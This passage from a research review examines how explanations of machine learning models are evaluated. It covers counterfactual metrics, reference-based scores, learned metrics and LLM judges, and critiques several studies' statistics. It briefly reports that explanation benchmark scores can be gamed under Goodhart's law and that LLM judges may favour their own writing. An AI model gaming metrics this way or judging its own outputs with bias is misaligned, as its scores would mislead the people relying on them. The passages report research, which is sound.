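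Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. All groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

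Because the added sentences also made the explanations longer, length might have caused the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this by writing long and short versions of each explanation, with and without neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average ratings were:

| Comparison | Higher | Lower | Difference |
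|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad explanation | 0.58 | −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Length and neuroscience had separate effects, each about a third as large as the effect of quality.

In a second study, participants compared a good explanation with a bad one and could also call them equal. They chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience, in 72.0% when both did, and in 51.7% when only the bad one did. Undergraduates accounted for most of the drop in the last case, where online workers still chose the good explanation about as often as when neither contained neuroscience. A third study found that plain references to the brain raised ratings as much as technical terms such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe".

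Later replications have had more mixed results. In a class on good scientific practice, Väth and colleagues had 887 students each rate how satisfying they found one explanation of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. Good explanations averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while bad ones averaged −0.04 and 0.07. The neuroscience mainly made the good explanation less satisfying. Results varied so much between year groups that a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 students.

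Väth and colleagues then ran an online study in which 430 people gave 1,624 ratings of explanations for all 18 findings. The neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, as in the original experiments. But experts were not significantly better than others at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some gave high ratings to mere restatements. The choice of finding affected ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did.

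A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants found that this kind of irrelevant detail had a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convincing they found the material or on mock juries' verdicts. Satisfaction ratings are therefore especially vulnerable to such detail.

In the original experiments, the same added sentence raised novices' ratings of bad explanations and lowered experts' ratings of good ones. A metric based on experts' annotations, as proposed, could therefore mispredict novices' reactions. That might be desirable in a measure of quality, but it would be an error in a measure of what novices find convincing.

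The added neuroscience was irrelevant, not false, so these experiments show only that material that explains nothing can satisfy people. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other preferences that do not depend on an explanation's accuracy. People tend to accept explanations of natural phenomena that appeal to a purpose, even when the phenomenon has none. They also like explanations that merely add an empty label for the phenomenon.

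### When the real reason seems implausible

Fit with prior beliefs conflicts with faithfulness when a system has a strange reason for its output. Jacovi and colleagues describe a hypothetical image classifier that labels a cat as a carnivore. An explanation method reports that the classifier detected the concept "whiskers". The cat in the photograph has whiskers, so the reader assumes the classifier detected them, but it had actually mistaken long blades of grass in the background for whiskers.

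Suppose a classifier labels a cat as a carnivore because it mistook the grass for whiskers. That explanation sounds absurd, but it is faithful. It is far more useful to an engineer than "It detected the cat's whiskers", which fits what the reader believes about cats but is false. An engineer can predict from the faithful explanation that the classifier may also label a rabbit in long grass as a carnivore.

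Combining the two properties into one score does not resolve the conflict, because the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose the false explanation scores 0.9 for fit and 0.1 for faithfulness, and the true one scores 0.2 and 0.9. With equal weights, the true explanation scores higher, at 0.55 against 0.50. If fit has a weight of 60%, the false one scores higher, at 0.58 against 0.48. A developer who chooses among explanations by readers' approval gives fit all the weight, and so selects against the explanations that reveal a system's faults.

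Liao and colleagues asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investment experience to rate the importance of 12 criteria for explanations from 1 to 5. Both groups rated faithfulness highest, with averages of 4.30 and 4.38, and put fit with prior knowledge tenth, at 3.23 and 3.71. But they were rating criteria in imagined situations. Readers cannot judge faithfulness from an explanation alone, so when they rate actual explanations, they may still favor those that fit their beliefs.

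A better response to an implausible reason is to give the reader evidence for it. Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting readers test their ideas on further cases. An engineer who doubts the explanation about the grass could remove the grass from the photograph, then add it to photographs of animals without whiskers. If the detected concept disappears and reappears with the grass, the engineer's beliefs will change and the explanation will start to fit them.

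Poor initial fit may therefore mean that an explanation needs more support, and is not necessarily a defect. If the bank's model did refuse Mara because she applied on a Monday, she would still have good reason to doubt a letter that said so. The bank could support the explanation by showing her that the model approves the same application when the date is a Tuesday.

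## Standard scores compared with readers' ratings

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether seven common metrics, none of which takes account of the reader, match people's average ratings. They trained models on three public datasets. One predicts whether a mushroom is edible from features such as its odour, one assigns people to one of seven weight categories based on their habits, and one predicts heart disease from clinical measurements.

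Liedeker and colleagues selected 85 computer-generated counterfactual explanations of the models' predictions: 30 about mushrooms, 30 about obesity and 25 about heart disease. They recruited 167 people online, who each rated 12 explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. The five answers were correlated, so the researchers averaged them into a single quality score.

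### Seven metrics

Sparsity is the number of features that differ between the original input, x, and the counterfactual, x′. Proximity adds up the sizes of the changes:

- Sparsity = Σ 1(xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ), where 1(…) is 1 if feature i has changed and 0 if it has not
- Proximity = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

Low values are supposed to be good for both. Numerical features first have to be rescaled, here to a range of −1 to 1, because otherwise a change of 200 euros would count 200 times as much as a change of one year. If the bank's data covers incomes from 0 to 8,000 euros a month and employment from 0 to 40 years, a change of 4,000 euros or 20 years counts as 1. The table compares two counterfactuals that would each have got Mara her loan.

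| Change | Sparsity | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 2,000 to 2,800 euros | 1 | 0.20 |
| Income from 2,000 to 2,200 euros, and employment from 2 to 3 years | 2 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |

The first is better on sparsity and the second on proximity. Neither metric measures whether Mara could more easily earn another 800 euros or wait a year.

The other five metrics use the training data or a model:

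| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Closeness | Average distance from the counterfactual to the five most similar training cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new outcome according to the model, multiplied by its probability according to a second model |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest training cases with a different outcome, divided by the distance to the nearest ones with the new outcome |
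| Completeness | Share of the SHAP credit of the five most important features that belongs to features the counterfactual changes |

### Weak correlations that change sign

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score, at 0.31. The trust score therefore accounts for just under 10% of the variation in quality (0.31²), and the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.10 to 0.49. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1.

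Those six correlations are small partly because opposite patterns in different datasets cancelled out. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). In the obesity dataset, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). In the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant.

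Diversity is on both lists, but its correlations have opposite signs. Even at the weakest values in each range, −0.38 and 0.37, they would be almost three standard errors apart, so the reversal is probably not due to chance. A developer who adjusted diversity to suit the mushroom ratings would probably make the obesity explanations worse.

Some of the four negative correlations for mushrooms repeat others, because proximity is a multiple of sparsity in this case. Every mushroom feature is a category, such as cap colour, so each change counts the same.

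### Which way the scale runs

Participants answered each question on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so lower numbers are better ratings. Yet Liedeker and colleagues interpret the correlations as if higher numbers were better. They conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity.

They do not mention reversing the scale, and their averages suggest that they did not. Understandability has the lowest average of the five questions, at 1.87, which is the best rating on the original scale but would be the worst on a reversed one. *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, an earlier study by Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, used the same questions and scale. About 75% of its participants found counterfactuals understandable, but only about 40% found them sufficiently detailed,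 which is consistent with understandability being rated best.

The choice of scale reverses every conclusion about direction:

| Finding | If 1 is the best rating | If 4 is the best rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: explanations with more changes got | better ratings | worse ratings |
| Obesity: explanations with higher completeness got | worse ratings | better ratings |
| All datasets: explanations with higher trust scores got | worse ratings | better ratings |

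The earlier study also supports the middle column for mushrooms. About 35% of its participants found explanations with one feature sufficiently detailed, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. If the middle column is right, people preferred explanations with *lower* trust scores, so the only metric with a significant overall correlation is correlated in the wrong direction. The published averages and correlations could have used different scales, so only the raw data can confirm which column is right. Either way, the correlations are equally strong, and the correlation for diversity changes sign between datasets.

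### Combining the metrics

Several weak metrics might predict ratings well together, so Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five types of statistical model. They judged each model by its R², which is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average rating. R² is 1 for a perfect model and negative for one that does worse than guessing the average.

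Linear models had an average R² of −1.25, so their squared errors were more than twice as large as those from always guessing the average. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best but still averaged −0.47. Liedeker and colleagues show one example in detail, predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best of 127 random forest attempts in that example used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33, but the average was 0.07.

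These failures are weaker evidence against the metrics than they seem. In each of the five rounds of testing, each model learned from 24 of the 30 explanations and was tested on the other six. With seven metrics, a model can easily fit chance patterns in 24 cases, which would explain why adding metrics often made the predictions worse.

### What 85 explanations can show

The number of explanations limits what the study can detect. More raters make each explanation's average rating more precise but do not add points to the correlation. With 30 explanations, a study would find a statistically significant correlation about 80% of the time if the true correlation were 0.5, but only about a third of the time if it were 0.3. A measured correlation of zero among the 25 heart disease explanations is compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.4.

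Liedeker and colleagues reply that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use. That is reasonable for a metric meant to replace people, and the study is good evidence that none of the seven metrics tracks readers' ratings closely in all three datasets. It is weaker evidence about which metrics work on which dataset, because about six of the 126 correlations in the separate datasets (seven metrics, six ratings and three datasets) would be significant by chance alone.

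The explanations may also have been too similar. Their quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, which left little variation for any metric to predict. All of them came from one method, which searches for counterfactuals that resemble typical cases with the new outcome. A comparison that included bad methods might produce higher correlations, because a metric may be able to identify terrible explanations even if it cannot rank decent ones. The participants were laypeople, and experts might have different preferences.

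### Similarity to a reference text

Researchers had found similar mismatches for explanations in words. The scores they used, borrowed from machine translation and text summarisation, measure how closely a text resembles a reference that people consider good. In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of causes and effects, including one in which a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity, and those with top marks for both became the references.

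The oldest score Clinciu and colleagues tested, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a text shares with the reference. BLEU-4 uses sequences of one to four words. A newer score, BLEURT, comes from a language model trained to judge similarity of meaning, so it can recognise a paraphrase. BLEURT had the highest rank correlations with people's ratings, 0.39 for informativeness and 0.34 for clarity, compared with 0.13 and 0.10 for BLEU-4. All of these are probably too high for explanations in general, because the researchers had removed the explanations that raters were almost evenly divided on between good and bad.

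Four of the explanations show how the scores go wrong:

| Explanation | Informativeness | Clarity | BLEU-4 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake." | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.52 |
| "Subsidy and harvest independently affect cost. Cost affects buys." | 6 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
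| "The grass is getting wet." | 1.5 | 7 | 0 | 0.16 |

BLEU-4 is zero for all four explanations because none shares a sequence of four words with its reference. BLEURT separates the two informative explanations from the other two, but people found the one with the highest score unclear. A single similarity score cannot represent both informativeness and clarity when the two ratings diverge, though they seldom did in this study, where their correlation was 0.82.

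Word overlap is especially unsuitable for explanations because it can miss the direction of cause and effect. "The alarm triggers the burglary" contains the same words as "The burglary triggers the alarm". A reference also gives only one way to explain something. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen et al., 2021) found that automatic comparison with reference explanations underestimated performance by up to 36% compared with experts' judgements. The comparison underestimated some models more than others, so it could also distort their ranking.

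Newer similarity scores have not solved the problem. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed metrics for all kinds of generated text and found that their correlations with people's judgements varied with the task, the dataset and the reference text. In one study it describes, new references by freelance writers were enough to improve a metric's correlation with ratings of faithfulness to the source text. Another found that word-overlap scores could identify poor systems but did poorly at separating mediocre systems from good ones.

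### A leaderboard and Goodhart's law

Leaderboards rank systems by a score, so developers have a strong incentive to raise it. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, examined the leaderboard for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A system has to answer each question and explain its answer by selecting the sentences that support it.

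One question asks for the area of the desert that surrounds the town of Ghanzi. People had marked two sentences as the correct explanation, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and the other giving the Kalahari's area. A system gave the right answer but selected the first sentence along with an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Half of its selected sentences were correct, and it found half of the correct sentences, so the F1 score for its explanation was 0.5. It would also have scored 0.5 if it had selected the sentence about the Kalahari's area instead of the one placing Ghanzi there. The leaderboard ranks systems by "joint F1", which combines the scores for the answer and the explanation.

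Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate ten real systems and five artificial ones, which they made by combining correct or random answers with correct, random or unselected sentences. Five people rated each system on 25 questions. Joint F1 correlated moderately with ratings of how well the explanation helped people understand where the answer came from, but most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5.

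The correct answers paired with the correct sentences ranked first on joint F1 by definition. But people rated them less usable than the output of seven real systems, and slightly less usable than the correct answers paired with every sentence from all ten articles the system had received. With only five raters per system, the order of systems with similar ratings is unreliable. Even so, if joint F1 measured what users wanted, the correct explanations should not have ranked in the lower half of the real systems.

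A factor analysis, which groups measurements that vary together, gave a similar result. It grouped automatic scores for answers with people's ratings of whether the answer was correct, but did not group Joint F1 with any of the human ratings. The analysis covered 20 measurements on only 15 systems, so the exact groups may differ in a larger study.

Schuff and colleagues also examined whether joint F1 had become less valid over time by calculating its correlation with people's ratings for the systems submitted in each 12-month period. The correlations fell from moderately positive to low and in some cases negative. The researchers attribute this decline to Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

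The law applies when a score is only linked to quality. At first, systems may score well because they are good. Once developers aim for the score, they also find ways to raise it without improving quality, and systems that use them come to dominate the ranking. For example, developers competing on sparsity might discover that a single change almost always suffices if it is large enough. "Had you earned 9,000 euros a month, we would have approved the loan" has the best possible sparsity but is useless to Mara.

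The HotpotQA results fit this account but do not prove it. The ten real systems spanned about three years, so an average 12-month period contained only three or four. With four systems, swapping the order of one pair changes Kendall's correlation by a third. Later systems may also have had more similar scores, in which case noise in the ratings would have weakened the correlation even if nobody had exploited the metric.

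Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that developers can exploit such scores in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*. They greatly raised a model's scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency without altering its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. Both metrics depend on how the model responds after words have been removed from a text, so a developer can improve the scores by changing only the responses to these incomplete texts.

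Schuff and colleagues recommend regularly retesting metrics against people's ratings and reporting several scores without averaging them. In their proposed ranking, a system shares first place unless another system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This makes it harder to win by doing well on only one score, but it may leave many systems tied. When they applied the ranking to the human ratings, 8 of the 15 systems shared first place, including an artificial one that gave random answers with the correct sentences.

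### Training a metric on people's ratings

If standard formulas do not match people's ratings, a program can learn to predict the ratings. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) did this for explanations of image classifiers in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They trained their metric, the PASTA-score, on about 633,000 ratings of explanations produced by 20 methods. Some explanations were heat maps, and others listed concepts the classifier had supposedly recognised.

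The ratings came from only 24 people, who each judged about 4,400 explanations. They answered six questions about each, including whether it was easy to understand and whether it matched how they would explain the predicted class themselves. The metric works as follows:

1. Lay the heat map over the image, or turn the list of concepts into a sentence.
2. Use a model trained on images and text to convert the result into a list of numbers.
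3. Add the class that the classifier predicted.
4. Feed everything to a small neural network trained to predict the most common of five people's ratings.

The network is trained to predict the most common rating, which hides disagreement among readers. If five people answer 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, it learns to predict 1, although the average is 2.8.

The PASTA-score also measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because the network receives no information about how the classifier works. For the classifier that mistook grass for whiskers, the faithful heat map would probably get the lower score. Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore suggest pairing the score with a faithfulness metric. They also propose using it to develop explanation methods that people find easier to interpret. That would make the score a target and expose it to Goodhart's law, since a method could learn to raise the network's prediction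 of what 24 people would prefer without becoming easier to interpret.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the network on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data, so it could not get good results by memorizing which photographs or methods people liked. This tests whether the metric works for new images and methods, but not whether it works for other kinds of data or for people with different preferences.

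Learned metrics for textual explanations work for some qualities but not others. The fact-checking classifiers that Feher and colleagues trained did well at detecting contradictions and statements that went beyond the evidence. But when the larger of their two models predicted whether an explanation was convincing, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's judgements. Predictions of overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.30 with people's ratings, but their average error was hardly smaller than from always guessing the mean (0.116 against 0.118).

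All three workers agreed on whether an explanation was convincing in 17% of cases, and on whether it went beyond the evidence in only 12%, so the raw ratings do not support the idea that people agree less about what is convincing. But ChatGPT broke ties only on the more objective questions, not on convincingness. The classifiers may therefore have done well on those questions partly because ChatGPT's judgements are easier for another language model to learn than people's.

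*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* tests PASTA's approach on a different kind of data. The explanations showed how much each feature of a football shot, such as the distance to the goal, raised or lowered a model's predicted probability of a goal. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations. The researchers dropped the part of PASTA that processes images and trained its scoring network on the new ratings. The network scored a good explanation above a bad one 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

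This shows that the scoring network did poorly on a new task even after retraining, not that the original PASTA-score fails on images. The researchers' own metric, which also considers faithfulness and stability, reached 64%. It too was trained on ratings of the same kind of explanation, and the researchers had removed the explanations people disagreed on most. Using a learned metric on a new task therefore requires new ratings, at least to check the metric and probably to train it.

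## Language models as stand-in raters

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, unlike a metric trained on people's ratings. In an early test, Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Mistral and people rate explanations of how a program classifies irises (*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, 2025). They concluded that the models could not yet replace people. One of the five statements they gave raters was "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." This statement is about the rater's own trust, so a language model's answer is useful only as a prediction of what a person would say.

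### Four roles and eight questions

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, had GPT-5.4 rate explanations on a much larger scale. They trained four types of model on synthetic data and three real datasets, then explained the models with five methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. GPT-5.4 produced 17,252 sets of ratings, 9,988 of them for explanations that consisted only of text. Each prompt had four parts:

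1. A role, such as "You are an end user with no technical background", with a sentence on what this person wants. The other roles were machine learning developer, data scientist and manager.
2. The context, including the dataset, the type of model and the name of the explanation method.
3. The explanation.
4. Eight questions, each to be answered with a whole number from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent) and a justification of up to 15 words.

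The questions covered simplicity, clarity, transparency (how clearly the explanation shows the model's inner workings), faithfulness and overall interpretability. They also covered task adequacy (whether there is enough information to judge the prediction), trust calibration (whether the explanation helps people trust the model neither too much nor too little) and actionability (whether it helps them take the right next step).

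One prompt describes a telecom customer with a predicted 90% chance of staying with the company. DiCE lists three sets of changes that would make the model predict that the customer will leave. In the first, total charges rise from 221 to 8,285 and the customer gains online backup, but the entry for device protection still reads "No internet service". An attentive judge could tell from the text alone that no such customer can exist.

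GPT-5.4 gave lower ratings in the role of an end user than in the role of a developer. The average gap was 1.84 points for simplicity, 1.51 for interpretability, 1.21 for clarity and 1.05 for actionability. The direction is plausible, but the prompt already included the statement that an end user just wants a clear, simple explanation. Faithfulness ratings also differed slightly between roles, although whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning does not depend on who reads it.

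Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged the ratings across all four roles before comparing them with people's ratings, so their main result does not show whether GPT-5.4 as an "end user" rates explanations as real end users do.

### A correlation of 0.693 from four explanations

Forty-eight participants recruited online rated explanations of a single customer's case, for comparison with the machine ratings. Four of these explanations were text only, two from SHAP and two from DiCE. Averaging the ratings for each of four explanations on each of eight dimensions gave 32 pairs of human and machine scores, which had a rank correlation of 0.693.

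Much of this correlation could come from differences between the dimensions. The following invented ratings show how:

| Explanation | Clarity, people | Clarity, model | Actionability, people | Actionability, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| C | 5.3 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| D | 5.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The model ranks the explanations in the reverse of people's order on both dimensions, so each correlation is −1. Pooling all eight pairs of scores gives a correlation of 0.52, because people and the model both give higher scores for clarity than for actionability. With eight dimensions, each separated from the next by the same gap in average score, the pooled correlation would be 0.97 even if the model reversed people's order on every one.

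GPT-5.4's ratings differed a lot between dimensions, averaging 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability across all the text-only explanations. A judge could therefore get a high pooled correlation by scoring explanations of this kind high on clarity and low on actionability, even if it couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

On individual dimensions, the correlation was 1 for simplicity and transparency, 0.80 for faithfulness, 0.39 for clarity, 0.20 for trust calibration and −0.89 for actionability. Each figure is based on only four explanations, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call them exploratory. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so a judge that ranked them at random on eight dimensions would have a 29% chance of matching people's ranking perfectly on at least one. The negative correlation for actionability is equally weak evidence that GPT-5.4 misjudges it.

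Subtracting each dimension's average before pooling would remove the artificial part of the correlation. But the study would still need more explanations, from more than two methods and more than one customer.

### What a judge can know about faithfulness

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings of SHAP and LIME explanations with automatic metrics. The ratings correlated at −0.127 with a removal test and at 0.749 with the stability of the feature ranking under small changes to the input.

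GPT-5.4 was given one explanation at a time, so it could not have observed stability, which requires comparing several. Its ratings must have depended on something that tends to accompany stability, and the name of the method is an obvious candidate. On average, GPT-5.4 rated SHAP 2.23 points higher than LIME for faithfulness, and SHAP was also generally more stable. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the correlation.

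Differences between explanation methods could explain nearly all of the correlation between faithfulness ratings and stability. Suppose a study has equal numbers of SHAP and LIME explanations, and every SHAP explanation scores higher than every LIME explanation on both measures. Even if the two scores are unrelated within each method, the overall rank correlation will be about 0.75. To test whether the ratings are related to stability itself, researchers would need to calculate the correlation separately for each method.

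The type of model may have had a similar influence. GPT-5.4 rated explanations of logistic regression, which is widely known as easy to interpret, highest for transparency and faithfulness. Researchers could test for such effects by hiding or swapping the names in the prompt. If an explanation's rating rises when its label changes from LIME to SHAP, the rating partly reflects the method's reputation.

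Explanations with a plot received higher average ratings on all eight dimensions, including faithfulness, than those with text alone. Adding a plot does not make the same attributions more faithful, though it may well make the explanation clearer.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, and the same argument applies to language models. A more capable model would still lack the information it needs, unless it could run the system and test what the explanation implies. Researchers can also have a language model predict the system's output from the explanation, then check the prediction against the actual output.

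A judge can answer narrower questions from text, such as whether each step of an argument follows from the previous ones. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested this with 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step. A language model replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical one. Three judges then decided whether the replacement followed from the steps before it. They also judged the original step, to measure false alarms.

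| Judge | Illogical steps detected (%) | Correct steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 |

The judges did worse when they had to search a whole solution for the error. They located the exact step in 56 to 68% of cases, and reported an error in 40 to 55% of the flawless solutions. They also overlooked omissions, giving an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness even when Mittal and Arike had deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of a solution. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the deleted steps, so they are not an independent human standard.

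Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" to mean that a solution is valid and complete. A solution can be both even if the model found its answer in a completely different way. Newer judges may detect more errors in a solution, but that still doesn't show whether the model used it to reach its answer.

A judge can also check a chain of thought for an acknowledgement that a hint influenced the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a small open-weight model matched people's labels for this 80% of the time. Using a judge is more useful than searching for the hint's words, because a model may repeat a hint and then reject it.

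### Agreement with people, criterion by criterion

LLM judges often seem to agree with people most on the content of an explanation and least on matters of taste. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, using explanations of why a piece of software had failed. Twelve people with a software background and three LLM judges marked 24 explanations as "pass" or "fail" on four criteria.

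| Criterion | Average agreement between judges and people (%) | Explanations passed by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86 | 91 |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 74 | 78 |
| Suggests what to do next | 88 | 90 |
| Is brief | 58 | 58 |

Porbeck and colleagues concluded that LLM judges can reliably replace people on the first three criteria. However, the last column also shows the agreement a judge would get by passing everything, and the LLM judges did no better on average. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is between −0.02 and 0.16 for every combination of judge and criterion, so agreement was close to chance.

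The explanations may have been too good for this test. The published figures imply that every explanation received a pass from at least half of the participants on each of the first three criteria. The study therefore contained no explanation that most participants considered bad on those criteria, so it cannot show whether a judge would detect one.

Porbeck and colleagues also found more encouraging evidence when they gave language models faulty code with an explanation and measured how often the models fixed the bug. They scored each explanation by combining the judge's four verdicts with two simple computed measures. In one set-up, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed the bug 89% of the time with explanations from the highest-scoring quarter, 34% with those from the lowest, and 50% without an explanation. But the same model wrote, judged and used the explanations, and some bugs may be easier both to explain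 and to fix.

Studies of conversational explanations have the same problem with lopsided labels. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions about a model by calling explanation tools. A judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether the chatbot's replies were faithful to what the tools had returned. But more than 91% of the replies were faithful, so a judge that always answered "faithful" would have done about as well. The judge agreed with people more than 80% of the time on whether replies used the earlier conversation coherently, which the chatbot did in more than 90% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the tools' explanations were faithful to the model.

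The CUBE study shows how a flawed measure of agreement can favour a useless judge. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, adapted the kind of rubric that teachers use to grade essays. It consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation gives a reason and whether it is free of superfluous sentences. The answers determine the type of explanation:

- A commentary states a choice and a reason for it.
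- A justification adds evidence.
- An argument adds emotional appeals or expressions of the writer's attitude.

The rubric also covers qualities such as coherence and plausibility, but leaves out faithfulness because it concerns a system's inner workings.

Two people and six language models applied the rubric to 920 explanations. The first measure of agreement gave partial credit when two raters chose neighbouring types. On the version of this measure that covers all the criteria, Command R+ tied with or beat the other five models on average. But it had classified 894 explanations as justifications, whereas the two people had chosen that type 406 and 229 times. Justification is the middle type, one step from both commentary and argument, so choosing it earned at least partial credit whichever of the three types the other rater chose. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues then designed a second measure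 that penalised overuse of one label. On that measure, GPT-4o came first and Command R+ last.

Other studies suggest that agreement between judges and people depends on how well defined the criterion is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used judges to evaluate explanations of circuits, the parts of a neural network that perform a particular task. Kappa between judges and people was 0.86 for accuracy on the task and 0.75 for the quality of the description, but 0.48 for the soundness of the plan to validate the explanation. People also agreed less with one another about the plan. *Play Favorites* (2025) likewise found higher correlations between judges and people on dimensions where people agreed among themselves.

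The results were worse for legal explanations. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether passages from European Court of Human Rights cases were sufficient to explain a predicted outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best "fair" (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4), and even that estimate was uncertain because it was based on only 30 documents.

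*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between judges' ratings of models' explanations and the ratings in a user study. The highest correlation was 0.498, for coherence. The reported significance level implies that this figure was based on only about 12 pairs of averages, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Two judges' ratings of trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.86, but a third judge's ratings showed almost no correlation with either.

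### Biases

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues repeated their text-only ratings with two other models. The table gives some of the correlations between the three judges:

| Dimension | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 and Mistral Small 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.80 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Faithfulness | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Interpretability | 0.67 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

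The paper describes the patterns as broadly similar, which is fair for GPT-5.4 and Claude but not for Mistral. Agreement between the judges is not evidence that their ratings are valid. All three may rate SHAP as faithful because of its reputation in the similar texts they were trained on.

Language model judges can also be too lenient. In Porbeck and colleagues' study, the judges passed 90% of the explanations on brevity, while people passed 58%. Judges may also favour long texts or be influenced by the order of the texts. Porbeck and colleagues recommend defining criteria precisely, judging each criterion separately, randomising the order and calibrating on examples.

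Judges also confuse different qualities. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a rating of relevance, for example, may partly reflect fluency. Judges' justifications for their scores can hide such errors, because they tend to sound plausible even when wrong. The XAI-Arena prompt required the model to write all eight scores before any of the justifications, so the justifications could not have influenced the scores unless the model reasoned beforehand.

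Some models can recognise their own writing and tend to favour it. To reduce this bias, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues asked judges only the separate yes-or-no questions, and used the answers to classify each explanation as "good" or "bad". GPT-4o then classified its own explanations as bad about as rarely as those of other models. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if GPT-4o's explanations were worse, similar rates could still mean it favoured them.

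### Using judges for screening

The main argument for LLM judges is cost. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues paid each participant £6.50 to rate six explanations. At that rate, one human rating for each of GPT-5.4's 17,252 evaluations would have cost about £18,700, and 48 ratings for each about £900,000. They suggest using the judge to screen large numbers of explanations and identify those that people should examine, not to replace people.

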